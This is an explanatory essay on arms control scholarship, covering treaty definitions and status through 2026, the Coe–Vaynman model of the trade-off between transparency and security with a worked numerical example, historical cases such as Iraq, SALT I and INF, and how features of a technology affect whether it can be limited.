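# Arms control scholarship and its relevance to catastrophic technology risk

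## What is arms control, and what do its scholars study?

Arms control is agreed restraint between potential enemies on weapons or military activity. States accept it to make war less likely, to make war less destructive if it happens, or to spend less on preparing for it. These three aims come from a 1961 definition by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, which scholars and government analysts still use. Because the definition is based on a measure's purpose rather than its content, it covers missile caps, demilitarised strips along borders, promises not to use certain weapons, and the "hotline" that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to communicate in a nuclear emergency.

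In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. That is fewer than one a year, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes any written agreement, even terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. A definition limited to bargains between equals would give a smaller number.

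Several related terms overlap with arms control. Disarmament means eliminating a kind of weapon. Nonproliferation means keeping weapons away from states that do not yet have them. Export control means that suppliers restrict what they sell. For example, the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their nuclear exports, and the Australia Group does the same for materials useful in chemical and biological weapons. Export control differs from arms control mainly in that suppliers do not need the consent of the state that worries them. Treaties mix these categories freely, as the catalogue in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) shows. The ban on chemical weapons, for instance, is a disarmament measure that shares the aims of arms control.

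### What the scholars argue about

If the aim of arms control is to prevent war, what counts as good arms control depends on what one thinks causes war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses this question to sort the field, following a remark by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Some scholars blame influence groups, above all the arms industry and the military establishments around it. They want disarmament, and think even a modest treaty is worth having if it weakens those groups. Others blame weapons that give an advantage to whoever shoots first, and want arms control to create stability. On this view, a missile defence system can be dangerous, because a country that could blunt its enemy's retaliation has more reason to strike first. A missile submarine makes a first strike pointless because it is hard to find and destroy. Still others blame particular states, and want arms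 control to limit the aggressive state more tightly than the peaceful ones. The United States and Britain tried something like this between the world wars, when they held Japan's navy to a ratio of six to their ten.

The historical record is a problem for all of these views. Disarmament talks in the 1920s and 1930s did not prevent the Second World War, and the heavily armed superpowers of the Cold War never fought each other directly. Defenders of disarmament answer that the interwar talks did not go far enough. The stability school needs to sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising ones, and its critics doubt that anyone can. Germany and Japan cheated on their interwar limits, which is a problem for the advantage view. The article concludes that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, which is plausible. If so, two governments can sign the same text for incompatible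 reasons, and a signature is weak evidence of goodwill.

Much of the remaining scholarship is about information. Vaynman asks why agreements are rare when both sides could save money and reduce risk by making them, and why some agreements require intrusive inspection while others rely on each state's own reports. Her answer involves uncertainty about the other side's domestic politics. A sceptical tradition, strong in Washington, holds that the United States should not limit its own forces in exchange for a promise that others might break. Researchers test such claims using archives, datasets, game theory and a good deal of physics and engineering, for example to determine whether a seismometer can tell a small bomb from an earthquake.

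### The parts of an agreement

An arms control agreement has four parts: obligations, monitoring, verification and response. The obligations are what each party must or must not do. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification is judging from that information whether the party is keeping the agreement, and compliance is behaviour that meets the obligations. The response is what the other parties do if they conclude that someone has cheated. People often call the whole process "verification", but it helps to keep the terms separate because a satellite can collect images, while a government has to decide whether a blurred one shows a violation.

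For example, New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, obliged each side to have at most 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). To monitor compliance, each side used its own satellites and other remote sensors (which the treaties call national technical means), exchanged data, and could make 18 on-site inspections a year under agreed rules. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes one kind of inspection, in which inspectors counted the warheads on a single missile. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could still count them.

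If the host had declared four warheads on that missile, a count of five covered shapes would not match the declaration. A matching count on one missile proves little about several hundred others, but the host could not safely overload any of them because it did not know in advance which one the inspectors would choose.

On January 31, 2023, the US State Department announced that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it had refused inspections, not because it had too many warheads. Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits but would host no inspections and send no data. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, since the treaty has no provision for one, and withheld its own data in return. Both governments continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement,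 according to the Congressional Research Service. The treaty's numerical limits therefore remained for its last three years, but most of its monitoring had stopped.

### Checking industry and checking arsenals

The checks that rival states make on each other's arsenals differ from those that an international agency makes on civilian nuclear industry. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026) complain that writers on AI conflate the two.

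The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors civilian nuclear programmes. Its safeguards combine accounting, inspection and surveillance to detect in good time if a state diverts enough nuclear material from power stations or laboratories to matter for a weapon. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification, which means checking whether a programme inside one country is what the government says it is. A state fails verification if it refuses safeguards or breaks their rules.

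Rivals have no standard agreement to adopt, so they write their own protocol, and noncompliance is any conduct inconsistent with it, such as deploying a missile that the treaty forbids. The protocol can be extremely intrusive or work entirely from a distance. The inspector's position also differs between the two settings. An IAEA inspector typically visits a state that has promised not to have nuclear weapons, and reports to an agency with 180 member states. A New START inspector visited a base that openly held nuclear missiles, and reported to the host's chief adversary. Panda and McKeon argue that in both settings politics has obstructed good verification more than technology has.

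### The main treaties

Seven treaties or groups of treaties come up repeatedly in the literature. The membership figures are from the Congressional Research Service, as of around mid-2025.

- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968, in force since 1970) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, and in return the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. It has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.
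- SALT I (1972), the product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers, at 1,054 and 1,618 respectively for those on land. A companion agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles until the United States left it in 2002.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF, 1987) eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew in 2019.
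- New START (2010) was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It continued a line of reductions that began with START I in 1991.
- The test ban treaties came in stages. A 1963 treaty bars nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a 1974 treaty limits American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and only 35 have. Its network of sensors already works: about 90 per cent of a planned 337 stations and laboratories are running.
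- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993, in force since 1997) bans chemical weapons and obliges its 193 parties to destroy any that they hold. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects both military and industrial sites.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972, in force since 1975) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties and no verification system of its own.

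### Where the treaties stand in late 2026

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that Russia and the United States keep to its central limits for another year. President Donald Trump called that a good idea but never formally answered, and on the day the treaty expired he asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. American officials object that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China replies that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Russia said in February that it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

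*The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes this as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. Strictly, there have been earlier gaps, and informal restraint has taken the place of law before. The 1972 freeze had a five-year term, after which the two governments agreed to keep observing it. Its successor, SALT II, never won the Senate's consent, and START I did not enter into force until late 1994. Unlike in 1977, however, when the two sides were already negotiating the next treaty, they have not started talks in 2026. A Kremlin spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

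In November Trump, Putin and China's president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and made no arms control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

The NPT, by contrast, remains in force. Its members meet to review it about every five years, and the conference that closed in New York on May 22, 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to one passage stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the passage, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American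 and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The failure doesn't change any member's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief pointed out in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026). The next review is in 2031.

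By July 2023, members of the chemical weapons ban had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. That achievement does not extend to undeclared weapons, and in 2024 the United States formally determined that Russia had used the chemical agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War's two-power model can work for three large nuclear powers. It sees more promise in agreements about AI in nuclear forces, but it has some stake in this view because it is launching a project on the subject.

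### Catastrophic technology risk

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology does harm on a scale that societies could not easily absorb, whether through attack, accident or loss of control. Deaths in the millions would qualify, though the exact threshold is a matter of convention. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example, and arms control developed around them. Biotechnology and advanced AI are newer examples, and both are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian as well as military applications.

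A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease. An engineered pathogen is one whose genetic material somebody has altered, for instance so that it spreads more easily or escapes a vaccine. Engineering one starts with a genetic sequence, which a computer can store and send as text. Commercial firms make DNA to order from such sequences, and a skilled laboratory can assemble the pieces and, for some viruses, grow live virus from them. Researchers in New York did this with poliovirus as early as 2002. Vaccine developers use much the same equipment and skills. An inspector can notice missing plutonium by weighing it, but the quantity of a pathogen is a poor guide to its danger because a laboratory can regrow a culture from one small vial.

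Advanced AI has a larger physical footprint, at least while developers are building it. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. In a training run, computers adjust those numbers over and over while processing enormous amounts of data. The work needs specialised AI chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run, and one can estimate it by multiplication:

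training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

Proposals for AI agreements often set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which the rules would apply, because outsiders can hope to count chips, buildings and electricity. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The finished model is much harder to track because it is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer chips than its training required.

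## Why do rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons?

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. Much of this spending cancels out. If two rivals each buy a hundred tanks, neither is safer from the other than if each had bought fifty, so both would gain by agreeing to the smaller number. Even if one would win an arms race, they could agree to the terms the race would have produced and save the money. Scholars have long made the same point about war, which destroys what the two sides could have divided by negotiation. But war is rare, whereas states normally arm without agreed limits.

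*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons because the access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to an enemy. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how the base is laid out, how well it is guarded and what else is in it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch a violation at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

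### The model

Coe and Vaynman turn this idea into a game between two states. State B may arm, and state A watches. (In the online appendix that Coe and Vaynman published with the article, both states can arm and both can watch, and the results are similar.)

In each period the two states divide something worth 1, such as disputed territory or influence over a neighbour. A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share. "Conflict" covers any costly response to B's arming, such as invasion, sanctions or a matching build-up. B decides whether to allow monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in new weapons.

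The investment costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once, and B can demand better terms from then on. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, with probability τ. This probability is low when B is closed and A has only spies and satellites, and higher when B is open. A never gets a false alarm. What A learns when B is open may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, and this second effect of openness drives the results.

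Without a deal, B stays closed and arms itself. A either accepts this or responds with war or an arms race. In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

A "closed deal" is one that A monitors without B's help. Proposition 2 in the article states that such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − F) − k

Here δ is the weight both states give to the next period relative to this one. N is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and F is what B gets if the deal collapses. S is the surplus, the total value of peace that remains after each side gets what it would have without the deal.

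The right-hand side is B's temptation, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. A can reward B with at most S, because A would prefer no deal to giving more. B loses that reward if its new weapons appear (probability λ) or if they don't but A detects the attempt (probability τ(1 − λ)). The inequality therefore sets a minimum value of τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

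If spies and satellites fall short of that minimum, B can open up. Proposition 3 gives two conditions for an "open deal". One is the same inequality with a higher τ, and with S and F adjusted because A could now attack while B is exposed. The other is

1 + δO − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where O is what A would get from a conflict while B is open, and C is what B gets with no deal. The left-hand side adds up what the two states could get by walking away. A could exploit what its inspectors have seen, and B could expel the inspectors and rush to arm. (The 1 is the current period's value, which the two have already divided.) The right-hand side is the value of permanent peace. If the walk-away values add up to more than that, no division will keep both states in the deal. Since O rises as B becomes more open, this condition sets a maximum value of τ, the security requirement. An open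 deal exists only if the minimum is below the maximum.

### A worked example

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that permanent peace is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Investing lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. A newly armed B could expect 8 from a conflict. While B is closed, a conflict would give A 5 and B 4 and destroy the remaining 1. The two states would also get 5 and 4 with no deal, so S is 1 and F is 4. A's spies detect one failed attempt in five, so τ is 0.2.

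The expected penalty for cheating is then 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) × 1 = 0.324, and the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1 = 0.62. The temptation exceeds the penalty, so no closed deal is possible. Spies alone would have to detect at least 61 per cent of attempts to make one possible.

If B admits inspectors, the outcome depends on how much each extra unit of transparency raises the value of a conflict for A and lowers it for B.

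| Conflict value shifted per unit of τ | Lowest τ that deters B | Highest τ that is safe for B | Open deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trade-off) | 0.61 | no limit | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.51 | no |

In the middle row, inspections that detect 75 per cent of attempts would work. They shift 0.275 of conflict value to A, the penalty for cheating (0.72) exceeds the temptation (0.67), and the walk-away values add up to 9.97, just under 10. In the bottom row, inspections good enough to deter B would reveal so much that A would rather attack. With these invented numbers, no deal is possible once the shift exceeds about 0.64 per unit.

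The article's most surprising result, shown in the top row, is that a deal is always possible when there is no trade-off, however strongly B is tempted to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, if B cheats, it gets only what it would have got without a deal, so A risks nothing by signing and both sides save the cost of arming.

The model also implies that the terms of a limit affect how closely A must watch. A country skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a total ban, because one hidden bomb matters much less when the other side expects a hundred. The trade-off is also milder where few secrets are near what inspectors need to see. A civilian reactor is large, and inspectors who visit one learn little about national defence. But turning nuclear material into a bomb takes so little space that it could be hidden on many military bases, and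 searching all of them would reveal a great deal. Distinguishability, or how easily an inspector can tell a military activity from a civilian one, matters for the same reason.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the Council linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament and put the burden of proof on Iraq. UNSCOM, a UN commission, inspected the country with the IAEA. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons Iraq no longer had.

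Coe and Vaynman argue that no deal with Iraq could have both exposed cheating and left Saddam Hussein's regime secure. Spies and satellites were not enough to detect cheating, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years after it. But inspections could endanger Saddam. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected him, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

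*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also relies on captured records, agrees that the regime feared for its safety but finds that this fear mattered mainly in the later 1990s. In the early years Iraq hid evidence because it expected each confession to bring more punishment. At Rashdiya, its laboratory for uranium centrifuges, workers stripped the building and removed the topsoil to get rid of traces. On August 7, 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. The government assumed that the other side now knew its secrets and stopped protecting them. Within two weeks it had led the inspectors to boxes of weapons documents on a chicken farm that Kamil owned.

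Being honest about its weapons did not free Iraq from sanctions. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) similarly argues that neither confession nor denial could end the sanctions, and adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates.

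The trade-off explains the quarrels over palaces and security offices well, but the concealment of the early 1990s less well. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the trade-off seems too strong. In their model, the state offering the reward always delivers it if the deal leaves that state better off, but the American government may have been unable to deliver. A former State Department official recalled that Congress would have attacked any drastic loosening of sanctions. The model also assumes that each side knows what is at stake for the other, but senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as proof of guilt.

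### Warships but not aircraft, 1921–1936

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had no inspections, and Coe and Vaynman quote officials who thought none were necessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but that hardly mattered.

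Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription had trained men throughout its civilian workforce. France insisted on inspections. There was evidence that inspections could work, because Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and the British and French governments both thought the officers had done it well.

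Britain refused to accept inspections itself. The Admiralty explained in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France saw how low the stocks were, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn in the Philippines.

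These documents are good evidence because officials wrote them for each other rather than to impress the public. They also count against the alternative explanation that states limited the weapons they considered offensive. Coe and Vaynman found that delegations discussed which weapons were offensive but never agreed, since each government described the ones it relied on as defensive.

### The Freeze proposal and SALT I

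In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. Moscow refused. American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants, and that without inspectors they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, a similar freeze that relied on satellites for verification. It limited launchers, such as silos and submarines, because satellites could count those but not the missiles themselves.

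Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites made a closed deal possible. The switch from missiles to launchers supports this conclusion, since it is hard to explain otherwise. But the Soviet Union had also caught up. A freeze in 1964 would have locked it into inferiority, as Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote, but by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so they had improved between the two proposals but were not new. The comparison cannot separate the effect of better satellites from the effect of Soviet parity.

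### The two rounds of INF talks

The INF missiles were on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape detection by satellites. So in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union thought the purpose was espionage. American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Some of them called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA wanted to drop inspections altogether.

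In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed permanent inspectors at the gate of just one missile plant on each side. The Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked much alike. An X-ray device at the exit could tell them apart by the size of the second stage without showing how the permitted missile worked. Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that its generals had exaggerated the danger. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev warned the Politburo in August 1986 that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the forces' weakness and disorder, but the civilians outvoted him.

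This case is the best evidence for the theory, because the inspection plan changed exactly as the theory requires and a treaty followed. In his memoir, the chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, described the problem as a trade-off between being certain about Soviet behaviour and protecting American secrets. But the first round also failed because the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as new American missiles arrived in Europe, which had little to do with inspections. By the second round, the Soviet Union also had a new leader who badly wanted an agreement.

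### How much the cases can show

The documents show that officials weighed the trade-off, often in nearly the same terms as Coe and Vaynman. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but put more American secrets at risk. Soviet behaviour is also consistent with this trade-off. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to lose, so it did not object to inspection as such. In 1963 it signed a ban on the nuclear tests that outsiders could detect from a distance, but underground tests, for which Washington wanted more inspections than Moscow would allow, remained legal.

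Showing that the trade-off prevented an agreement is harder, because several things changed at once in each case. Coe and Vaynman also judge how severe the trade-off was partly from the statements of people arguing for or against a treaty, some of whom were insincere. According to the appendix, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own side would have found unsafe, because they expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

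Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. And since they study rivals who negotiated, we can infer little from their evidence about rivals who never tried.

### Is domestic politics the real obstacle?

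Some earlier scholars, including the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, considered disputes within governments the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that these disputes result from the security risks of inspections. Hawks in Washington doubted that weak monitoring would catch Soviet cheating, while doves thought it would. If inspections had carried no security risk, both governments could have accepted enough of them to satisfy the most suspicious hawk.

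This reply works only if some level of inspection would satisfy the hawks. Some opponents of a treaty object to its limits and cite verification because it sounds like a more neutral argument. Agencies of the same government also disagree about how dangerous inspections are. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all government facilities under a chemical weapons ban, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies opposed it. The Politburo's vote against Akhromeev came out of a similar dispute. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on who wins these domestic arguments.

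In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest, makes its rivals less sure how it will behave, and that this uncertainty makes agreements more likely. Uncertainty is greatest when a government thinks the other side is as likely to have strong incentives to cheat as weak ones.

Uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that used to trust each other "hedge" by replacing informal understandings with a written agreement and a limited exchange of information. States that used to expect cheating try cooperating, which Vaynman calls "risking", but only with intrusive monitoring.

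A simple calculation shows why the second route needs inspectors. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 6 without inspections but only 3 with them, because it finds out sooner. If the government is 90 per cent sure that the rival would cheat, the deal has a negative expected value either way. At 50 per cent, the expected value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 without inspections and 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 with them, so an inspected deal is now a reasonable bet even though the government still does not trust its rival.

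Vaynman's opening example is again the INF Treaty. In September 1987 President Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Her account explains why the two sides became willing to try, and the earlier article explains which inspections they could accept, so the two are compatible. But since both explain the same treaty well, this one case can settle little about why rivals agree to limit weapons.

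Upheaval is also much more common than arms control, since governments change every few years in most countries. So upheaval at most creates an opportunity for agreement. It can also get in the way, because rivals have reason to doubt a long treaty with a government that may soon lose power.

### Do rivals want advantage more than savings?

The historian John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that many governments want limits that hurt the other side more. He doubts that governments negotiate mainly to save money or reduce danger. His main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird believed American electronics would produce better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build, and in 1969 he proposed a dozen sites. The Senate approved the first phase only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird then backed strict limits for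 both countries, since Congress would not pay for more sites anyway. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four, he pressed for a treaty that would allow the United States four sites for every Soviet one.

The final treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites. Laird and his allies won a withdrawal clause and kept the right to test some defences, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. The United States accepted weaker verification to keep its options open, not to protect secrets.

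Coe and Vaynman answer that a government that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so the desire for advantage cannot by itself prevent a deal. This holds if the side that gives up more can get something else in return. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and in return the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer's own examples suggest that rivals who both seek advantage can agree when they want different things or have different expectations about the future. Such agreements may not last, because one side is waiting for a chance to leave.

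### Does arms control fail when it is most needed?

The strategist Colin Gray made the most sweeping claim in *House of Cards* (1992), which he called the arms control paradox. According to the library catalogue LibraryCat's summary, he argued that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in significant limits. Limits are therefore easy to agree on only when states are friendly and don't need them.

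Gray's argument still has followers in Washington. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies it to Russia and China. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that both countries arm to overturn an international order that the United States wants to keep, so they have no common interest with it in stability. He favours talking to them but not negotiating. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, points out that the United States stopped nuclear tests and put off modernising its weapons after the Cold War, while China went on to expand its arsenal. In a foreword, the nuclear strategist Keith Payne adds that hostility has to ease before arms control can make progress.

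The timing of the INF Treaty fits Payne's claim. SALT I fits it less well, because President Richard Nixon signed it in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Gray's followers can reply that SALT I did not matter much, since the Soviet Union went on adding warheads. But if every treaty between enemies counts as unimportant, no evidence could refute the paradox. Testing the paradox requires a measure of a treaty's importance that does not depend on how the treaty turned out.

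The sharpest disagreement, between Gray and the Coe–Vaynman model, is over what would happen if a safe method of inspection became available. Coe and Vaynman would expect agreements to follow, because in their model even bitter enemies can save money through a deal if inspections are safe. Gray would expect the enemies to find another reason to refuse. Even if the model is right, Gray's pattern could still appear in practice, since hostile states have more to gain from cheating and more to fear from what inspectors might learn.

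The current situation partly tests whether rivals avoid agreements because inspections could expose secrets. Satellites can see silos, submarines and bombers at least as well as they could in 1972, so Washington and Moscow could freeze their launchers again without on-site inspections. Such a freeze would not limit the number of warheads on each missile, but neither did SALT I. The two governments have not signed a freeze since New START expired, and the risk of exposing secrets cannot be the reason.

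Weisiger (2024) offers a simpler explanation in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. Leaders see little harm in having no agreement because nothing as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis has happened recently. They also worry that a government that looks eager for arms control will have to make concessions elsewhere, for example over Ukraine. In the Coe–Vaynman model, making an offer does a government no harm and reveals nothing. But for real governments, offering to talk can look like weakness, so the two sides may never get as far as arguing about inspectors, even when a deal would leave both better off.

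## Which features of a technology make it easier or harder to limit?

Inspections expose more secrets for some weapons than for others. Dual use alone cannot explain this difference, though people often cite it, because nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, armoured vehicles carry cash, and artillery triggers controlled avalanches to protect roads. Dual use also cannot explain on its own why states have limited tanks but not cyber weapons, because every modern arms control agreement has limited something with a civilian use.

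In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features are especially important. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high if the military and civilian versions look different, are developed and deployed differently, and are slow to convert from one to the other. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations. It is high if the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap.

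An agreement needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low. High integration worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because more of a country's other equipment resembles the inspected item or is located next to it.

### The four combinations

Since about 1970, long-range missiles have been easy to distinguish from space rockets and have had few uses. In 1962, American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space launch sites were, but reported that the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch facilities. Washington therefore wanted inspectors at both space and missile sites when it proposed a missile freeze in 1964. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. Satellites could monitor the missiles without revealing much else.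 Vaynman and Volpe predict that agreement has the best prospects for technologies with these features, and SALT I followed in 1972.

Vaynman and Volpe's account differs from Vaynman's earlier one with Andrew Coe, which credited better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 intelligence estimate pointed to physical differences between the rockets rather than sharper satellite images. Both factors probably helped, as did the growth of the Soviet arsenal.

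Civilian production of nuclear material is hard to distinguish from military production, but the material has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often find such a plant but usually could not tell what went on inside. Monitoring therefore has to be intrusive, but it reveals little about a country's other forces. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider military danger. In such cases, Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to require intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities, as the NPT does.

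Tanks are easy to distinguish, but armies keep them on the same bases as much of their other equipment, so an inspector who comes to count tanks might also learn a great deal about the rest. The prediction is that governments will rely on their own intelligence or restrict the inspectors. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let inspectors count tanks but limited where they could go and for how long. The Korean armistice confined inspectors to named ports of entry.

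Since 1970, military and civilian space technology has been hard to tell apart and has had many uses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because an agreement would need intrusive monitoring that neither side could safely accept. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By the 1980s satellites also served ordinary military forces and commercial shipping, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting them could create an "unacceptable risk".

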